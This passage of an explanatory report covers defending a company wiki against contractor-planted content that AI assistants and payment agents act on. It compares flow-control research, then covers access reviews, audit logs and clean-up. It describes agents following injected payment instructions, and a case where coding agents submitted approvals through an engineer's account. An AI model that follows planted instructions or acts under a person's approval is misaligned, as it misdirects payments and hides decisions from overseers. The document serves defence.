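| Basic agent with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 38% |
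| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 64% | 65% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 53% |

The completion rates come from runs without attacks. Policy checks stopped every attack on both FIDES and a basic agent, but FIDES completed more office and banking tasks because it hid the text. Completion fell most in banking, where many tasks require reading a file and following its instructions. Paying a supplier according to a wiki page is the same kind of task. FIDES completed more tasks with o1, a stronger model, so better models may recover some of the loss.

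The attacks used fixed wording, but rewording should matter less here than for a filter, because the check depends on where the text came from. The labels and policies still have to be right. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attackers used, but Dunmore would have to work out its own labels from the wiki's edit rights. Costa and colleagues also note that the isolated model can still return false content, such as an empty summary, unless the policy requires the content itself to be trusted.

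Later tests also found large drops in completed tasks. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent limited to tools that seemed relevant to the request completed 83.7% of tasks. Adding a policy like that of FIDES reduced this to 33.2%, while a different policy based on the origin of data left it at 62.5%. In *SPA* (2026), flow control cut successful attacks from four in 949 to none, but it also cut completed tasks from 53% to 29%. That is a large loss for stopping four attacks, though attackers who adapted might have succeeded more often without flow control.

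*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent designed to recover some of the lost work by creating a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted text. The copy takes on the lower trust level, returns an answer from a fixed list and disappears, leaving the main agent's level unchanged. The system completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and the researchers observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. However, a misled copy can still choose a false answer from the list, and Dunmore could not list acceptable account numbers without already knowing the correct one.

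These designs also take more time and computation to run. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies flow control to an agent's command line, took 25–34% more time and used 24–55% more tokens. It also found that blocking actions without offering a way to approve them can stop legitimate work. A firm of Dunmore's size is unlikely to build such a system, but it can follow the same principle by not letting the payments agent read pages that contractors can edit.

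### The cost of closing pages

Open editing keeps a wiki current because anyone who notices a mistake can correct it. After the pages are separated, a contractor who finds an error on one of the 2,960 pages they can no longer edit has to leave a comment or tell someone, and people don't always bother. An outdated account number can misdirect a payment just as a false one can, so closing too many pages could cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

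Contractors may also be the people who know the answer. Dunmore's finance contractor is setting up the new software and probably understands its payment screens better than any accountant. If the assistant ignored everything the contractor wrote, it would answer questions about the new software from instructions for the old one.

Limiting readers has a cost too. If the contractor writes a guide to claiming expenses, all 200 staff need it, not just 15. Opening five such guides to everyone would add

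5 × (200 − 15) = 925

page-reader pairs, for a total of 1,525. This is more than double the 600, but only about 0.25% of the original 600,000, so Dunmore can afford a few exceptions.

The firm should be strictest where a wrong edit would do the most harm. Contractors could edit the expenses guide directly, and the assistant could quote it with the author's name, as long as no agent acts on it. Changes to the approval steps need a draft that an accountant approves. Bank details would be safer in the accounting system, with a link from the wiki, so that the payments agent never takes them from a page that contractors can edit. Only the two or three employees who maintain those details should be able to change them.

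## Reviewing permissions and removing access

Dunmore's permissions could be correct in January and out of date by June if, for example, the finance contractor moves to a warehouse project but keeps the right to edit the supplier page. An access review is a periodic check of whether each account, link and application still needs the permissions it has. It differs from three related controls in its timing and purpose.

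| Control | When it happens | Question at Dunmore |
|---|---|---|
| Initial approval | Before the contractor gets access | Does the software project require changes to the supplier page? |
| Continuous monitoring | All the time | Why did the contractor edit 80 pages last night? |
| Access review | Every few months | Does the contractor still need to edit the supplier page? |
| Removal at contract end | On the last day | Have we closed the account and any links or applications that came with it? |

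Monitoring won't flag a contractor who can still edit but hasn't done so for six months, but it can track changes to permissions. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents draft data-sharing rules and people approve them. Software flags any draft that adds a permission or weakens a prohibition and sends it to two approvers instead of one.

### Why permissions accumulate

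People request access when they need it but rarely ask for it to be removed. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024), ten specialists in account management estimated that, on average, 22.8% of permissions in mid-sized and large organisations were excessive.

Groups can make it hard to see who has a permission. Some products let one group contain another, so Dunmore's IT department might put a "software testers" group inside the finance group. Anyone who later joined the testers could then edit finance pages, but the person adding them would see only the name of the testers group.

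Files can stay shared after the reason for sharing them has ended. In *Forgotten But Not Gone*, Khan, Hyun and colleagues (2018) studied 100 cloud storage users and found that files often stay shared through inertia. The researchers showed each participant ten files from their own Dropbox or Google Drive account. According to UIC Engineering's *Clearing the Cloud*, many had forgotten storing a particular file, and some files were open to former colleagues who had received access years before.

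Links persist in the same way. *Gone in Six Characters* (2016) scanned a sample of shortened web addresses and found 414 that led to Google Drive folders. Forty of these folders, or about one in ten, let anyone who found the link add files. That measurement is ten years old and covers only shortened links, so it doesn't give a rate for company workspaces today.

Connected applications add access that a file's owner may never have approved. *If You Can't Beat them, Join them* (2017) analysed 183 Google Drive users and 131 outside applications. Collaborators who connected applications to shared files caused at least 39% more privacy loss than the users themselves did. The study measured what applications could read, but an application with edit rights could reach shared files in the same way.

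### A review at Dunmore

Suppose Dunmore has never separated its pages, so the finance contractor can still edit all 300 in the Finance teamspace. The IT manager starts by listing every outside account, every link that allows editing and every connected application. Dunmore has 12 contractors, but the list contains 19 outside accounts, nine links and six applications.

GitLab's *Access Review Procedure* compares each system's accounts with the personnel department's list of current staff. Dunmore's payroll doesn't include agency workers, so the IT manager compares the 19 accounts with current contracts instead. Seven don't match any current contract, and the manager closes them immediately.

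The other 12 take longer, because the IT manager has to combine each person's personal, group and teamspace permissions. In *An Inverse Approach to Windows' Resource-Based Permission Mechanism* (2023), working out one user's rights to ten folders with Windows' own display took an average of 14.47 minutes. At that speed, checking 12 contractors against 300 finance pages would take

12 × 30 × 14.47 minutes ≈ 87 hours.

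The manager can avoid most of this work by checking each teamspace's default once, and then looking only at pages with their own permissions.

Next, the manager takes the pages that outsiders can edit and ranks them by the number of employees whose assistants can retrieve each one. Four of the pages are shown below.

| Page | Outside accounts, links and applications that can edit it | Staff who can retrieve it | Does an agent act on it? | Order of review |
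|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier payments | 3 | 15 | Yes, to pay invoices | 1 |
| IT help | 4 | 200 | Yes, to answer support tickets | 2 |
| Expenses guide | 1 | 200 | No | 3 |
| Old trade-fair plans | 9 | 6 | No | 4 |

The supplier page ranks third by number of readers, but the manager moves it to the top because an agent uses it to send money.

Each page then needs a named owner, who explains why each outsider will need to edit it for work in the next three months. The finance manager can explain this for the supplier page. The IT manager probably can't, and the contractor has an interest in keeping the access. Written explanations can become a formality. One specialist whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed had required reviewers to add a note to each permission, and one reviewer typed question marks in every box. Dunmore could ask for a project name and an end date, which someone else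 can check.

The finance manager says the contractor needs the supplier page and its four sub-pages until September, so the IT manager removes the contractor's right to edit the other 295 pages. In Notion, this means lowering the teamspace's default access level. The IT manager also turns off links that nobody can explain and makes applications read-only where their job allows it. When a permission is disputed, GitLab gives the person's manager seven calendar days to confirm it, and removes the permission if the matter isn't settled by then.

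Finally, someone has to check that the changes worked. GitLab requires evidence, such as a fresh list of users. Dunmore could also create a test account with the same memberships as the contractor and use it to try to edit a page in each teamspace.

GitLab also does a "lookback review" of what an account did while it had access it should not have had. For Dunmore's seven leftover accounts, the IT manager would look for edits made after the contract ended. An account used after its owner left needs to be investigated as well as removed.

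### Reviews that ask only who can read

Many reviews focus on confidential material. A reviewer at Dunmore would check the permissions for the payroll files and board papers, see that no contractor could read them, and approve them. The reviewer would be right about the contractors' permissions, but an agent that follows instructions on the supplier page could still use the finance manager's access to read the payroll files.

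Such a review might leave out the supplier page, because account numbers that appear on every invoice are hardly secret. If the page were included, the reviewer would ask whether the contractor needs access, and the answer would be yes, because the contractor has to read the page to set up the new software. Unless the form separates reading from editing, that answer also renews the contractor's right to change the account number. Reviewers therefore need the option to remove edit rights and keep read access.

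Even a complete list of editors doesn't show who wrote the text. *Subjects, Not Authors* points out that traditional models of access control record who holds a right, but not who wrote what the holder signed. A permissions review would therefore miss the contractor's text if an accountant had pasted it in without checking it.

### What current tools cover

Microsoft Entra, which manages accounts for Microsoft 365, has a tool for reviewing guest access. Microsoft's *Manage guest access with access reviews* explains that a company can ask either a decision-maker or the guests themselves to confirm that the guests still need access. Dunmore should choose a decision-maker, because a dishonest contractor would claim to still need it.

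Tenable's *5.3.2 Ensure 'Access reviews' for Guest Users are configured* notes that a review can also remove a guest's access if no reviewer responds, although this may temporarily lock out someone who needs it. That is a reasonable risk for edit rights, since a contractor who loses them will soon report the problem.

Entra's reviews cover accounts, so they miss people who edit through an Anyone link without signing in. They also miss some guests who were invited to SharePoint under an older one-time passcode system and have no Entra account. Microsoft advises administrators to find these guests with SharePoint's external sharing report, which covers one site at a time, so a company with many sites would have to run it for each one and combine the results.

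Microsoft also tested an AI agent that recommended whether to approve or deny each permission. According to Microsoft, the agent considered whether the person had signed in, whether colleagues in similar positions had the same access, whether their employment had ended, and what earlier reviewers had decided. A contractor who edits the supplier page every day would look like an active user whom earlier reviewers had approved. None of the listed signals covered which AI assistants read the page or what those assistants could do. The agent could handle only 35 decisions per review. Microsoft withdrew the preview on 27 March 2026 after customer feedback and plans to use what it learned in its ordinary review tool.

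Notion's *Audit log* describes a record of edits, permission changes, connected AI tools and changes to Custom Agents. The record is available only on the Enterprise plan, starts when the company upgrades, and goes back up to 365 days. For events on a page, workspace owners can see whether the page was shared externally, which could help the IT manager find pages open to guests. However, a page shared only with members counts as internal. The finance contractor is a restricted member, so their access would probably not mark the page as external.

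Notion also keeps AI activity logs that record who used an AI feature, the type of event and when it happened. Both logs record events, so Dunmore still has to check the supplier page's current permissions to find out who can edit it today.

### When a contract ends

A review can find an account that someone forgot to close, but only when the next review comes round. If Dunmore misses removals at random times and reviews accounts every T days, a forgotten account stays open for an average of

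T / 2 days.

That is about 46 days with quarterly reviews and 183 with annual ones, plus the time each review takes. GitLab checks quarterly for people who have left. Notion says it ends its own employees' access within 24 hours of their last day, which is a better deadline for removing contractors than the next review.

With automatic expiry, no one has to remember to remove a contractor's access. Notion offers it for temporary members from its marketplace, but if a contractor came from an ordinary agency, Dunmore would have to remove them by hand.

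Notion cuts off a removed member's access immediately, but if that person rejoins within 30 days, it restores their private pages, shared pages, groups and teamspaces. If the finance contractor leaves on 30 June and returns on 20 July to update the warehouse manual, they would regain access to the Finance teamspace, which is unrelated to the new job. Restoring access this way saves work when someone removes an employee by mistake, but Dunmore should check a returning contractor's permissions on the first day.

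SharePoint can set guest access to expire too. Practical 365's *SharePoint Sharing Involved Only* explains that the expiry doesn't cover access through membership of a Microsoft 365 group or a Teams team, so a guest may still be able to open files that way afterward. Any employee who is allowed to share files externally can also invite the guest back.

### Evidence on whether reviews work

Baumer and colleagues tested how well people review permissions in an experiment with 102 participants, mostly students of business informatics and IT security in Germany. Each participant played the manager of an invented marketing department. They received a page describing what each team did, then decided whether to keep or remove each of 160 permissions, half of which were excessive.

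Participants kept 56.1% of the permissions, when the correct share was 50%. Excessive permissions made up 50% of the total before the review and 21.6% of those kept. Based on these averages, a typical participant removed about 61 of the 80 excessive permissions, along with nine that staff needed. The reviews took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per decision. Spending longer did not generally improve accuracy, although the six people who finished in six minutes or less did noticeably worse. Two participants approved or rejected everything.

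Reviewers in real companies may remove far less. Baumer and colleagues cite a case study in which they revoked only 1.2% of the permissions they reviewed. If 22.8% had been excessive, as the specialists estimated, and every removal had been correct, the excessive share afterwards would still have been

(22.8 − 1.2) / (100 − 1.2) ≈ 21.9%.

The two figures come from different sources, so the company in the case study may have had fewer excessive permissions to begin with. But real reviewers probably do approve too many permissions, because removing one can annoy a colleague, and if the removal stops that person working, everyone knows who made the mistake. A wrongly approved permission may go unnoticed for years, and earlier reviewers share the blame.

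Changing the default answer had a modest effect. When the software preselected "reject", participants kept 51.8% of permissions, compared with 57.8% when it preselected nothing. They also finished sooner and found the task less frustrating, but their accuracy did not improve significantly because they removed more permissions that people needed. Dunmore might accept those extra mistakes for pages that an agent acts on, since the people affected can ask for their access back.

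Two of the four researchers work for Nexis, which makes the review software used in the experiment. The German government supported the research, and the team published its data.

Better review screens help mainly with speed. *To authorize or not authorize* (2014) compared a new review screen with two commercial products in a study of 340 people. The new screen made reviewers more efficient in five of seven scenarios, but improved accuracy in only one task and reduced it in another.

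These studies concern permissions in general. None tested whether reviewers recognise when edit access to a wiki page is dangerous, or whether reviews reduce attacks through AI assistants. The measurements of links and connected applications are from 2016 and 2017, and none of the studies counted forgotten guest accounts in company workspaces. However, the experiments support keeping each review short. Dunmore's owners would be more likely to decide carefully on 40 important edit rights than on several thousand.

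### Cleaning up after planted content

Removing an account prevents further edits but leaves its earlier text in place. If the IT manager closed the contractor's account on Friday, the assistant would still give out the account number that the contractor planted on Monday. Dunmore should first stop any agent that uses the page and hold payments to the supplier. On the Enterprise plan, workspace owners can also turn off Notion's AI features for the whole workspace. The clean-up then has five steps.

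1. **Find the account's edits.** Notion's audit log can be filtered by person, and people whom the company has removed remain searchable. The log shows that an edit took place, but someone has to open the page's history to see what changed. A contractor who made 10 edits a day for 120 working days would have made 1,200. At a minute each, checking them would take 20 hours, so Dunmore should start with the pages that came top in its review.

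2. **Restore earlier versions.** Restoring last week's supplier page would also undo any correct changes that accountants had made since, so someone has to put those back. An earlier version may contain another planted number. The finance manager should therefore confirm the restored details with the supplier by telephone.

3. **Refresh the index.** A restored page should reach the assistant quickly, like any other edit. Deleted pages may take longer to disappear completely, because Notion allows itself up to 60 days to delete the vectors it made from them. That is a deadline for deletion, and does not establish whether the assistant can still retrieve the text in the meantime. Dunmore should ask the assistant the original question again and check which pages it uses.

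4. **Trace saved answers.** Searching the whole workspace for the false account number should find the three pages into which colleagues copied it. A false approval rule is harder to find, because the assistant may have reworded it each time. The AI activity logs can narrow the search to people who used the assistant between Monday and the correction. Dunmore should ask them what they saved, including in emails and spreadsheets outside the wiki.

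5. **Check what agents did.** Notion records when a Custom Agent ran and who triggered it, and lists its page edits under the agent's name. It does not record everything the agent did during a particular run. Dunmore would have to look for payments, emails and web requests in the systems where they took place.

An agent is even harder to trace if it works through a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology company whose coding agents acted through the lead engineer's account. The company's records showed which account had approved each software change, and transcripts showed which approvals an agent had submitted, but neither showed who had made the decision. In one period, every change to the main version of the software had the required approval, but an agent had submitted the approval for 71 of them.

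If Dunmore's agent used the finance manager's account, a payment it made to the false account number could appear in the records as the manager's own. The IT manager would need the agent's transcripts to tell whether the agent or the finance manager made the payment, and should save them before closing any accounts or deleting any pages.
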